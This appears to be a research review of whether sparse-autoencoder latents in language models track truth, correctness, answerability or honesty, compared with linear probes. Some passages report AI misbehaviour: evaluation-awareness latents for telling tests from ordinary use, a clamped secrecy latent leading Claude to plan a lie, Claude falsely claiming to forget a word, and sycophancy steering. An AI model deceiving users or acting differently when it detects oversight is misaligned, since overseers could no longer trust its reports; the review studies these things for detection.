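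At layer 31, the best single latents were about 80 percent accurate on new SQuAD questions, compared with about 90 percent for a linear probe. Each latent needed only a fitted slope and intercept, while the probe had a weight for every coordinate. Single latents also exceeded 80 percent on each of the four other answerability datasets when they were chosen using examples from that dataset.

These results depend on the model and the dictionary. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B and in base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, the best latents reached only about 70 percent. Unofficial dictionaries for an instruction-tuned Llama model contained no sufficiently accurate latent. Answerability is also closer to knowledge than to truth, since a perfect answerability latent would show that a passage gives Lofting's year of birth, but not whether 1659 is the right answer.

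A latent can also score highly by detecting something that only correlates with the target. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for the best single latent in Gemma-2-9B for each of many datasets. On a dataset of real and fake news, a single latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.968. According to an automatically generated description, this latent responds to conspiracy theories and secretive organisations. Such a latent would detect fake news very well in this dataset but would not help determine whether a simple factual statement, such as "Chicago is in Canada", is true.

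Other accurate latents were even less related to the target. One separated ChatGPT text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the data and found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A probe on the full activation picked up the same flaw in the data, so the problem isn't unique to sparse autoencoders, but it does mean that a "truth latent" found on one dataset needs testing on another.

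### How closely the best latents match the probe's direction

The answerability tests also compared the directions of the latents and the probes. Probes trained on different samples of the data had very similar directions. The top latents had low cosine similarities with the probes and even lower ones with each other. The most accurate latent had the highest cosine similarity with the probes, but it was still low.

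This comparison used encoder directions, which are the right counterpart for a probe's weights, so the low cosines do not come from comparing the wrong vectors. A latent and a probe can still agree on most questions when their ordinary cosine is low. For example, if the probe is right on 90 percent of questions and the latent on 80 percent, they are both right on at least 70 percent.

Cosine values are available for a related concept, evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) computed the difference between mean activations for test prompts and ordinary prompts in Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, a small Google model, then looked for the latents with the highest cosines on each side.

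| Latent points towards | Highest cosine | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 0.198 | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Ordinary use | 0.179 | 0.174 | 0.164 |

If these six latents were perpendicular to one another, they could account for about 20 percent of the direction's squared length. But the cosines may be little better than chance. This model's activations have 1,152 dimensions, far fewer than those of Gemma-2-9B, so chance matches tend to be closer. The dictionary has at least 15,800 latents, judging by their index numbers. Among that many random directions, the best cosine would be around 0.13, or higher if the activations varied mostly along a few dimensions. Shuffling the labels and repeating the search would show whether 0.198 is higher than expected by chance.

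The text that activates the six latents gives no reason to think that it does. Nayan and colleagues found that one of the latents on the evaluation side corresponded to digits and capital letters, and two on the other side to fragments of text in various languages. They also ranked latents by the difference in their average strength between the two kinds of prompt. None of the top six were among the six with the highest cosines.

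Only one of the latents they examined had a meaning that seemed relevant. It corresponded to words for "statement" in several languages, which would suit the wording of benchmark questions. Its average strength was 12.3 on benchmark-style evaluation prompts, 0.04 on casually worded ones, and 1.7 or less on all the prompts from ordinary use. So it detected one format of evaluation and missed the other. A latent for true statements about cities might similarly miss true statements about arithmetic.

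Nayan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and the target was weak, since the best probe for this model had an AUROC of only 0.68 on questions about whether the model was under oversight. A dictionary is unlikely to contain a clean latent for a distinction that the model barely represents. Truth probes for simple facts are much more accurate, so the low cosines here do not imply equally low ones for truth.

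### How many latents it takes

If one latent captures a concept, a classifier should gain almost nothing from using more latents. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a historical figure was a politician, whether a headline made the front page and whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the tests used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents.

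For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression on the k latents whose average activations differed most between positive and negative examples. On almost every dataset, performance kept rising as k went from 1 to 512. A few datasets showed a sudden jump at some value of k, which would be expected if a particular latent were essential, but on most the rise was fairly smooth. Dictionary size had little effect, but dictionaries with more active latents per token gave better probes.

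If performance rises smoothly as k increases, this suggests that the concept is spread over many latents, but the selection method may also contribute. Ranking latents by average strength can place weak but reliable ones too low, so the best latent for a task may enter the classifier only at a larger k. Scoring every latent separately, as in the answerability tests, would be more likely to find the best one.

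Kantamneni and colleagues then asked whether latents would help a hypothetical researcher who already had ordinary probes. The researcher had five standard methods, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks, and used whichever did best on validation data. When probes on 16 and 128 latents were added to the options, with up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, the researcher picked a latent-based probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly.

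They expected latents to help more when data was poor, because a classifier that uses meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent, and flipped up to half of the labels. The latents did not improve average performance in any of these conditions. The same was true for Llama-3.1-8B with a dictionary of about 128,000 latents, roughly 55 of which were active per token.

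Some of the 113 datasets come close to testing truth, including TruthfulQA and a set of science questions, with answers marked true or false. Kantamneni and colleagues also give detailed scores for a random sample of the datasets. The sample includes one on everyday physical tasks, one on common sense and one on moral judgements, which is further from factual truth. The table shows AUROCs for probes on the whole activation and on 128 latents from each of two dictionaries, which differ in L0, the average number of active latents. All the probes use only the last token.

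| Dataset | Whole activation | 128 latents, L0 of 68 | 128 latents, L0 of 408 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday physical tasks | 0.885 | 0.836 | 0.854 |
| Common sense | 0.695 | 0.689 | 0.708 |
| Moral judgements | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.794 |

A group of 128 latents, less than 1 percent of even the smallest dictionary, recovers most of the signal in all three cases. On the common sense dataset, it beats the probe on the whole activation by 0.013. This appears to be the only dataset in the detailed results where last-token latents have a visible lead. With dozens of datasets, one margin of that size could easily be luck, and neither method does well on this dataset.

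A single latent did have an advantage when some of the labels were wrong. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences that linguists have marked as grammatical or not, one latent from the dictionary of 1 million latents seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. It often fired on sentences labeled grammatical, such as "He will can go". Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models relabel 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label differed from the original for 25 percent of them. On those sentences, the latent matched the new labels more often than a logistic regression on either the whole activation or 128 latents.

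Part of that advantage comes from how the comparison is set up. A classifier that reproduced the original labels perfectly would score zero on the disputed sentences, and a coin toss would score 50 percent. Over all the sentences, the latent and the two larger probes were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse on the undisputed ones. Still, the example suggests that a truth latent, if one exists, could be useful for datasets with debatable answers, such as TruthfulQA, because a latent that formed without labels has not learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes.

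### Detectors that read every token

Latents have been more competitive when the classifier uses the whole text rather than only the last token. The usual method is max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest activation across the text. Max-pooling suits latents because one that fires on a suspicious phrase may be inactive by the end of the answer.

Kantamneni and colleagues examined max-pooling because Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had found that latents slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting text about biological weapons. That comparison favoured the latents because the ordinary probe also used the maximum of each activation coordinate. A single coordinate usually has no meaning of its own, so its maximum is not very informative.

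A fairer competitor learns which tokens to pay attention to. Its score for a text is

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v)

where xₜ is the activation at token t and v is a probe direction. The weights aₜ add up to 1 and are largest for tokens whose activations point along another learned direction, q. Kantamneni and colleagues compared all these methods, using 128 latents.

| Comparison | Share of datasets on which latents won |
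|---|---|
| Latents at the last token against ordinary probes at the last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled latents against ordinary probes at the last token | 19.6% |
| Best latent method against best ordinary method, including the attention probe | 8.7% |

The paper reports 60 datasets, but its detailed results list 46, and the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of those. More than half of the apparent advantage of pooled latents disappeared once the ordinary probe could also use the whole text. On the dataset about everyday physical tasks, the attention probe reached 0.903, compared with 0.790 for max-pooled latents from the higher-L0 dictionary.

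The strongest positive result for latents comes from RAGLens, a detector that Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*. It checks whether a language model's answer is faithful, meaning that it stays within the documents the model was given. An answer that is faithful to a false document can be untrue, so a latent for faithfulness need not be a truth latent.

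RAGLens takes each latent's maximum activation over the answer's tokens and keeps the latents that carry the most information about the label. It then fits a separate curve for each latent and adds up the results. Because the curves need not be straight lines, a latent can have little effect until its activation passes some level and a large effect after that. In the tests, this classifier outperformed logistic regression on the same latents.

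Xiong and colleagues compared RAGLens with about 20 other detectors on two datasets of human-labelled answers from Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B. The table gives AUROCs for RAGLens, the best of the other detectors, and SAPLMA, a small neural network that classifies a model's activations.

| Model and dataset | RAGLens | Best other detector | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, RAGTruth | 0.841 | 0.746 | 0.711 |
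| Llama2-7B, Dolly | 0.876 | 0.795 | 0.650 |
| Llama2-13B, RAGTruth | 0.896 | 0.850 | 0.803 |
| Llama2-13B, Dolly | 0.857 | 0.842 | 0.709 |

RAGLens won all four comparisons, by 0.015 to 0.096. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the autoencoder, because RAGLens differs from SAPLMA in how it combines tokens and in its kind of classifier, as well as in its use of latents. None of the other detectors was an attention probe on the full activations, the kind of baseline that removed more than half of the pooled latents' wins in the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues. These results show that latents contain a strong signal about faithfulness, but not that they contain a better one than the activations do.

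Xiong and colleagues also reduced the number of latents from 1,024 to 1. Performance fell as they used fewer latents, but much more slowly when they kept the most informative ones than when they kept a random selection. Some latents evidently matter far more than others, but no single latent performed as well as the group.

The most important latents were specific. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strongest predictors of an unfaithful answer was a latent that responded to numbers and times the documents did not support, such as an age that none of them mentioned. A latent that predicted faithful answers responded to prominent words from the documents. A detector built from such latents combines evidence of several kinds of error and does not need a general latent for falsehood.

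Xiong and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why max-pooling works for rarely active latents. Suppose an answer has T tokens, and on each token a latent fires with a small probability that is higher by Δp in unfaithful answers than in faithful ones. If it rarely fires even once in an answer, the information that its maximum carries about the label, in bits, is approximately

I ≈ π(1 − π) T (Δp)² / (2 ln 2 · p̄)

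where π is the share of unfaithful answers and p̄ is the average of the two firing probabilities. The information is proportional to the length of the answer, so a latent that is almost useless on any one token can become useful over a long answer. The last token alone is the case T = 1.

However, the formula assumes that all answers have the same length. In a longer answer, every latent has more chances to fire and the model has more chances to add something unsupported. Max-pooled latents could therefore predict unfaithfulness partly by measuring length. The same problem applies to factual errors, so a test of pooled truth latents should compare answers of similar length.

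RAGLens was more accurate with the latents' raw values than with their values after the encoder had set the negative ones to zero. With Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was 0.781 against 0.761 on RAGTruth and 0.687 against 0.564 on TofuEval, a dataset of summaries. Much of the useful signal on TofuEval was in the negative values that the encoder removes, which matters for any search that uses single latents.

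### Whether the latents work on new kinds of text

The answerability tests included four datasets on which the latents and the probe had not been trained. IDK resembles SQuAD, while BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions. A third contains equations, some with an unknown variable. A fourth asks for the age of a famous actor or of someone with an invented name. At layer 31, with latents and probes from the SQuAD data, the results went in different directions:

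- On the equations, several latents and the probe all did well.
- On IDK, a few of the top latents matched the probe.
- On the celebrity questions, some latents did considerably better than chance, and the probe did badly.
- On BoolQ, the latents did badly.

The probe's results also varied a lot with the sample of SQuAD questions used to train it. At layer 20 both methods generally did worse. When the search started from BoolQ, results on the other datasets could be much worse, possibly because BoolQ's unanswerable questions are all made the same way, by pairing a question with a passage from a similar example.

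At layer 20, the dictionary contained good latents for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrity questions, but the search on SQuAD had found different ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* therefore attributes the failures partly to the search. Someone with labels for only one kind of question cannot tell which of the latents that are accurate on it will also work on other kinds. The same difficulty would affect truth, since a researcher who searches with statements about cities might choose a narrow latent and overlook a more general one.

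Groups of up to five latents were more accurate than single latents on SQuAD, but on the other datasets they did no better than the best single latent, and sometimes did worse. So larger groups did not transfer better, even though they had higher cosine similarity with the probe.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on latents often transferred less well than logistic regression on the whole activation. They compared the two methods on eight of their datasets after changing the test examples, for instance by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression did better overall.

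In one of these cases, a latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text. The researchers then tested the phrase in 15 languages and found that the latent was most active in English and did not respond to the French version. Tests on English data alone would not have revealed that the latent represented the English phrase rather than the concept the task required.

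The researchers also tested whether irrelevant latents caused the failure. They had a language model rank eight latents per task by how relevant their descriptions seemed, and removed the least relevant. This helped on two of the three tasks, but the gains were much smaller than the losses from the change of data. Most of the failure therefore came from relevant latents that were too narrow.

For RAGLens, transfer depended on the variety of the training data. The table shows AUROCs for detectors based on Llama2-7B.

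| Training data | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on AggreFact | Tested on TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.881 | 0.802 | 0.764 |
| AggreFact | 0.533 | 0.833 | 0.612 |
| TofuEval | 0.775 | 0.616 | 0.785 |

The detector trained on RAGTruth, which covers summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data, lost little performance on the other datasets. The one trained on AggreFact, which covers a single task, was close to guessing on RAGTruth, and with Llama2-13B it scored 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. Xiong and colleagues did not run an ordinary probe for comparison, so we can't tell from the table whether latents transfer better or worse than full activations.

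The transferred detectors usually beat the model's own judgement. When Llama2-7B reasoned step by step about whether an answer in RAGTruth was faithful, its verdicts had an AUROC of 0.484. The activations evidently contained information that the model did not use in its verdicts, and the latents preserved enough of it to be useful.

### The tests side by side

The tests use different targets and measures, so scores in different rows are not comparable. The two figures for evaluation awareness are not comparable either, because one is a cosine and the other is an AUROC.

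| Test | Target | Model and dictionary | Latents used | Result for latents | Result for a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Truth of a given answer | GPT-2 small, layer 6, 24,576 latents | 1 | Under 6% of variance | Over 35% of variance, layer not given |
| *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* | Answerability | Gemma 2, layer 31, about 131,000 latents | 1 | Accuracy about 0.8 | Accuracy about 0.9 |
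| Nayan and colleagues | Evaluation awareness | Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, at least 15,800 latents | 1 | Cosine of 0.198 with the probe | AUROC 0.68 |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Right answers about physical tasks | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 128 | AUROC 0.854 | AUROC 0.885 |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Right answers about common sense | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 128 | AUROC 0.708 | AUROC 0.695 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Faithfulness to documents | Llama2-7B | Many, max-pooled | AUROC 0.841 | AUROC 0.711 (SAPLMA, without the same pooling) |

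## Latents that come close: known entities, honesty and talk about truth

The single latents closest to a truth latent represent related properties, such as whether the model recognises a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found latents in Google's Gemma 2 models that fire almost exclusively on names the model recognises, and others that fire almost exclusively on names it doesn't. These latents work for basketball players, films, cities and songs, and changing them changes the model's answers. They cannot separate true statements from false ones, but they show that a dictionary can contain a single latent for a fairly abstract and general property.

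### Latents for names the model recognises

Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 names from Wikidata, a public database, and had Gemma 2 complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labeled a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, labeled it unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels are imperfect because a model can guess a song's genre without knowing the song.

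They then recorded which latents fired at the last token of each name, using dictionaries for every layer, and gave each latent a separation score:

s = f_unknown − f_known

Here f_unknown is the share of unknown names on which the latent fires, and f_known is the same share for known names. A latent that fires on every unknown name and no known one scores 1. For latents that detect known names, the score is f_known − f_unknown. If we ignore how strongly a latent fires, a score of s corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5 + s/2.

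To find general latents, the researchers scored each latent separately on players, films, cities and songs, then chose the one whose lowest score was highest, which ruled out latents that responded only to films, for example. They also excluded latents that fired on more than 2 percent of tokens in ordinary text. The best latents were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the chosen latent for unknown names fires on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", all small changes to famous names.

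Another test used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. One of the models tested was Llama 3.1 8B, on which Ferrando and colleagues had repeated the search.

| Share of new songs on which the latent fires | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known-name latent | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but the unknown-name latents do not fire on many of the new songs. A latent that fires on 53 percent of unknown songs has an AUROC of at most 0.765, even if it never fires on a known one. Some of the missed titles may reuse familiar phrases.

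Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these latents merely detect predictable text, since the words of a famous title are easy to guess. They compared the latents' activations with the probability the model gave to each token of ordinary text and found no correlation above 0.07.

### What changing these latents does

The dictionaries were trained on base models, but the latents also affected the chat versions, which have learned to decline questions they cannot answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names of each type. They added a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations at the end of the name and at the tokens between the question and the answer.

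Adding the unknown-name latent raised the refusal rate to nearly 100 percent for all four types. It also made the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the known-name latent reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model invented a date of birth for a made-up athlete, Wilson Brown. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction.

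These effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-name latent did not reduce refusals. The steering changes were also large, about twice the length of a typical activation in those layers. In one example, the unsteered model said that Leo Barnhorst, an unknown player, was born in Berlin. Moderate steering made it refuse, but stronger steering made it start calling him a soccer player.

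The latents seem to work partly by controlling whether the model looks up facts. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, copy facts about a name to the end of the prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown-name latent made these heads attend less to the name, and adding the known-name latent made them attend more. Steering also slightly changed how the model answered a yes-or-no question about whether it was sure it knew a name.

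### A recognised name in a false statement

The statements "LeBron James was born in Akron" (true) and "LeBron James was born in Cleveland" (false) begin with the same words, so the known-name latent fires equally strongly on "James" in both. On a set of such pairs, its AUROC for truth at that position would be exactly 0.5, however well it detects known names.

The same latent could look like a correctness latent when the model writes the answers itself. Suppose a model recognises half the names in a set of questions, and correctly answers 80 percent of the questions about those names and 10 percent of the rest. A latent that perfectly tracked recognition would then have an AUROC of 0.85 for correctness, but an AUROC of 0.5 among the recognised names. To test whether a latent tracks correctness, researchers should therefore compare right and wrong answers about names that the model recognises.

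Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a natural example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that replaces part of the computation in each layer with sparse latents, 30 million in all. A group of "can't answer" latents appears to be active by default whenever the model answers as an assistant. "Known answer" latents suppress that group when the model recognises the subject.

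When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no record of him. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer latents, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing the same latents in a question about Michael Jordan sometimes led to replies such as "Hypothetical". Activating the unknown-name latents alone did not make the model refuse the Jordan question. The interventions also had to be large compared with the latents' normal activations, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

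Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. Several known-answer latents were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse to answer. The model seems to have answered because it recognised Karpathy's name, even though it did not know the answer. A monitor that treated these latents as a sign of correctness could have accepted the false answer. We don't know how often this mechanism explains false answers, because the researchers selected their case studies from successes and estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try.

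### Latents that predict wrong answers

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for latents that predict whether an answer will be wrong. They used the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model, and removed the questions it refused to answer. For each latent at layer 13, they took the difference between its average activation before correct answers and before incorrect ones, then divided that difference by its standard error. They again chose the latent with the best worst-case score across types of name. They excluded basketball players because the model refused almost all of those questions.

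On new questions, the chosen latent had an AUROC of 0.732. This is the best evidence here for a single latent that tracks correctness, because the model wrote the answers and the same latent worked for films, cities and songs. Some of the score could still come from recognising names, as in the example above. Ferrando and colleagues do not report a linear probe's score on the same questions, so we can't tell how much of the available signal the latent captures.

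A latent can also respond to whether someone else's answer is correct. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports such latents in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The researchers computed the difference between activations on sycophantic answers, which agree with the user regardless of the facts, and non-sycophantic ones. They then approximated this vector as a sum of three decoder directions. One of the three corresponding latents appeared to fire on correct answers.

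They tested that latent on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, by running the model on each question once with each option filled in. According to the summary, the latent fired most strongly on the correct option 56.1 percent of the time, and the model itself scored 68.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the latent's improvement over guessing is about 70 percent as large as the model's.

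But another passage describes the test as classifying answers as correct or incorrect. If 56.1 percent is the accuracy on that task, the result is much weaker, because guessing would give 50 percent on a balanced set. Three other latents did equally well, so this was not a unique correctness latent. The text that most strongly activated this latent suggested it might respond to repeated phrases. The result also did not replicate on TruthfulQA, where the latents from the sycophancy vector were much weaker classifiers.

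Code suits this research because tests can show whether a program works. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) adapted Ferrando and colleagues' method to Gemma 2 2B, using a benchmark of 1,000 basic Python problems. They counted a program as correct if it passed all three of its tests. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and searched all 26 layers for latents that predicted success or failure.

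The best latent for each outcome had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Their F1 scores were very different, however. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged programs that really belong to the category) with recall (the share of the category that the latent flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The latent for incorrect code had an F1 of 0.821, and the latent for correct code had 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that models represent errors as detectable anomalies but have no comparable representation of correctness.

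The difference probably has a simpler explanation, which is that only 29.9 percent of the model's programs passed. A detector that called every program incorrect would therefore have a precision of 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.824, slightly higher than the latent's.

| Category | Latent's precision | Latent's recall | Latent's F1 | F1 from always naming this category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
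| Incorrect code | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Correct code | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 | 0.460 |

At these rates, the latent for incorrect code would flag about 98 of every 100 programs, including nearly all the working ones, so it would be almost useless as an error alarm at that threshold. The latent for correct code improves slightly more on its baseline, but it appears to respond to formatting.

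Tahimic and Cheng chose different latents for the interventions, based on how much more often each fired for one outcome than for the other. Adding the latent for correct code fixed 4.04 percent of the faulty programs and broke 14.66 percent of the working ones, which would lower the pass rate from 29.9 percent to about 28.3 percent.

Removing the same direction from the model's weights broke 83.6 percent of working programs, while removing a control latent's direction broke 19.0 percent. The model often produced comments or nothing at all instead of code. The direction therefore matters for writing code, but this result doesn't show that it represents correctness.

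### Honesty and deception latents

The best-known evidence for honesty latents dates from 2024, when Templeton and colleagues changed Claude 3 Sonnet's behaviour by clamping individual latents, which means holding them at fixed values. They chose values well above those seen in ordinary text. Clamping a latent for secrecy at five times its maximum led the model to use a scratchpad, where it reasoned before replying, to plan a lie to the user.

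In another experiment, researchers asked Claude to forget a word. A language model cannot erase text it has just read, but Claude claimed to have done so. Just before this reply, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. Clamping it at twice its maximum made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. Clamping a different latent, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate reply.

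These results show that the latents can affect whether the model is honest, at least on this prompt, but not that the honesty latent is normally active when the model is honest and inactive when it is not. A latent that represents descriptions of candid people could have the same effect by making the model write like a candid person. Templeton and colleagues ask separately whether a concept is reliably present when its latent fires and whether changing the latent produces related behaviour. The forgetting experiment addresses only the second question.

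### How they do on the four tests

None of these studies compares a latent's direction with that of a truth or correctness probe, so alignment is unknown. The table covers the other three tests.

| Latents | Classification | Generality | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown names (Ferrando and colleagues) | Good for recognition, but chance for truth at the name | Four types of name and three models | Strong effect on refusals in the smallest model, weaker in the others |
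| Uncertainty (Ferrando and colleagues) | AUROC 0.732 for wrong answers | Films, cities and songs | Not reported |
| Known answers (Lindsey and colleagues) | Not measured, and active before a false answer | A few prompts | Led to invented answers or refusals, but only with large changes |
| Openness and honesty (Templeton and colleagues) | Not measured | One prompt | Produced an accurate reply |
| Correct exam answers (from the sycophancy vector) | 56.1% on MMLU | Much weaker on TruthfulQA | Not tested for correctness |
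| Code correctness (Tahimic and Cheng) | AUROC about 0.6 | One benchmark | Broke more programs than it fixed |

The latents for names have the best overall results, but they don't target correctness. The uncertainty latent would be a good candidate for intervention experiments and a comparison with a probe, because it targets correctness and generalizes reasonably well.

### Mentioning truth and tracking it

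Labels can make a dictionary appear to contain a truth latent when it does not. Neuronpedia, an online library of latents, lists one from layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B that a language model automatically described as "references to the concept of truth". When this latent fires, it raises the probability of continuations such as "fulness" and "/false", which naturally follow the words "truth" and "true". This suggests that the latent responds to the words themselves.

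Neuronpedia lists a second latent, from layer 16, that is described as relating to truth and transparency. It raises the probability of "truth", "Truth" and the Spanish word "verdad", so it may represent truth as a topic in more than one language. Neither latent's description suggests that it fires on "Paris is in France" but not on "Paris is in Egypt".

The latents also fire rarely for a general truth latent, on 0.065 and 0.078 percent of tokens, or roughly one token in 1,500 and one in 1,300. Ordinary text contains many true statements, so a latent that fired at the end of each one would probably be much more active. These low rates don't rule out that the latents track truth only in certain contexts.

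A better test independently varies whether a statement is true and whether words about truth are present. The table shows how an ideal latent of each kind would respond.

| Statement | True? | Latent for mentions of truth | Latent for true statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Silent | Fires |
| Paris is in Egypt. | No | Silent | Silent |
| It is true that Paris is in France. | Yes | Fires | Fires |
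| It is true that Paris is in Egypt. | No | Fires | Silent |
| It is false that Paris is in France. | No | Fires | Silent |
| It is false that Paris is in Egypt. | Yes | Fires | Fires |

The researcher would run many such sets of statements and compare the latent's activations on true and false statements within each type of wording. Activations at the last token show how the latent responds after the model has processed the whole statement, while earlier tokens show whether it responds to the words "true" and "false". A latent that only detects mentions of truth would have an AUROC of about 0.5 within each type. But if the false statements in a dataset tended to begin with "It is a myth that", the same latent could appear to detect falsehood.

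Interventions need a similar control. A latent that raises the probability of the word "true" will push a model towards answering "True" regardless of the statement. To prevent this, researchers can ask the model to answer "A" if the statement is true and "B" if it is false, then swap the letters in half of the prompts. Intervening on a latent that represents the model's judgement should still change the verdict, while intervening on one that only promotes the word "true" should have little effect.

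A latent can respond to mentions of a concept and also track the concept itself. Ferrando and colleagues' uncertainty latent activates in ordinary text on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire is under investigation. It also predicts the model's own errors, though researchers who examined only those text examples would have thought it merely detected mentions of uncertainty. A latent with "truth" in its description could likewise track truth, but only a test on labelled statements can establish that.

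## Whether there is a single truth direction to find

If a model stores truth along several directions, or along different ones for different kinds of statement, even a perfect dictionary would contain no single latent that matches a truth probe. The evidence suggests that larger models have a fairly general truth direction, but that training a probe on one narrow dataset usually yields a mixture of this direction and more specific ones.

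### The direction that flips with negation

Probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on statements with "not" in them. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this failure with a second truth direction. They give each statement two signs. The first, τ, is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They then approximate the statement's activation as

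â = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements on the same topic and of the same form, affirmative or negated. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is one that reverses under negation. Ordinary least squares finds the t_G and t_P that bring â closest to the real activations, using equal numbers of statements from each dataset. The table shows what the formula gives for four statements.

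| Statement | τ | p | Activation minus μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Spanish word "dos" means "two". | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| The Spanish word "dos" means "enemy". | −1 | +1 | −t_G − t_P |
| The Spanish word "dos" does not mean "enemy". | +1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| The Spanish word "dos" does not mean "two". | −1 | −1 | −t_G + t_P |

Both true statements contain +t_G, but only the affirmative one contains +t_P. A probe built from only the two affirmative statements, using their difference of means, points along t_G + t_P and separates them perfectly. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, this direction gives the true negated statement a score of ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖². The score is zero if the two vectors are equally long and negative if t_P is longer, in which case the probe scores the false negated statement above the true one.

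In the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC for t_P was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in Gemma, LLaMA2 and Mistral models.

A truth direction fitted on affirmative statements can rank negated statements almost completely backwards. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted such a direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. Its AUROC was 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where a general direction reached 0.954. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. If these two directions are equally long, t_P must be about 1.6 times as long as t_G in this model.

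This geometry could prevent a sparse autoencoder from learning a latent along t_G, even though the direction exists. Suppose t_G and t_P are perpendicular. If the dictionary has separate latents for t_G, −t_G, t_P and −t_P, every statement in the table needs two active latents. A sparsity penalty favours one latent for each row of the table instead, because each statement then needs only one. The absolute cosine between each of the four row latents and t_G is 0.71 if t_G and t_P are equally long, and 0.54 with the ratio of lengths from Vicidomini's model. The latent for true affirmative statements would miss every true negated one, which limits its AUROC to 0.75 on a balanced set. These are predictions from the geometry, not measurements, and training on ordinary text could produce different latents.

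There may also be more than two directions. Bürger and colleagues averaged the activations within each dataset to remove variation unrelated to truth, and found that two dimensions explained over 60 percent of the remaining variation. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" did not reveal a significant third dimension. But after removing t_G and t_P, they could still separate true from false statements about cities, along a direction that did not work for other topics. They infer that some topics have their own features that correlate with truth, and describe the truth subspace as at least two-dimensional. A probe trained only on statements about cities will include the feature for cities, so the latent closest to the probe may also be specific to cities.

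### How many dimensions a correctness probe uses

Cho and colleagues tested how many dimensions best predict their correctness target on TruthfulQA. They used partial least squares, which picks directions one at a time by how strongly they vary with the label, and trained a probe on the first k directions. For all 11 models, the probe did best with 2 to 8 dimensions and worse with more. In GPT-2, for example, AUROC fell from 0.758 with 3 dimensions to 0.621 with 32.

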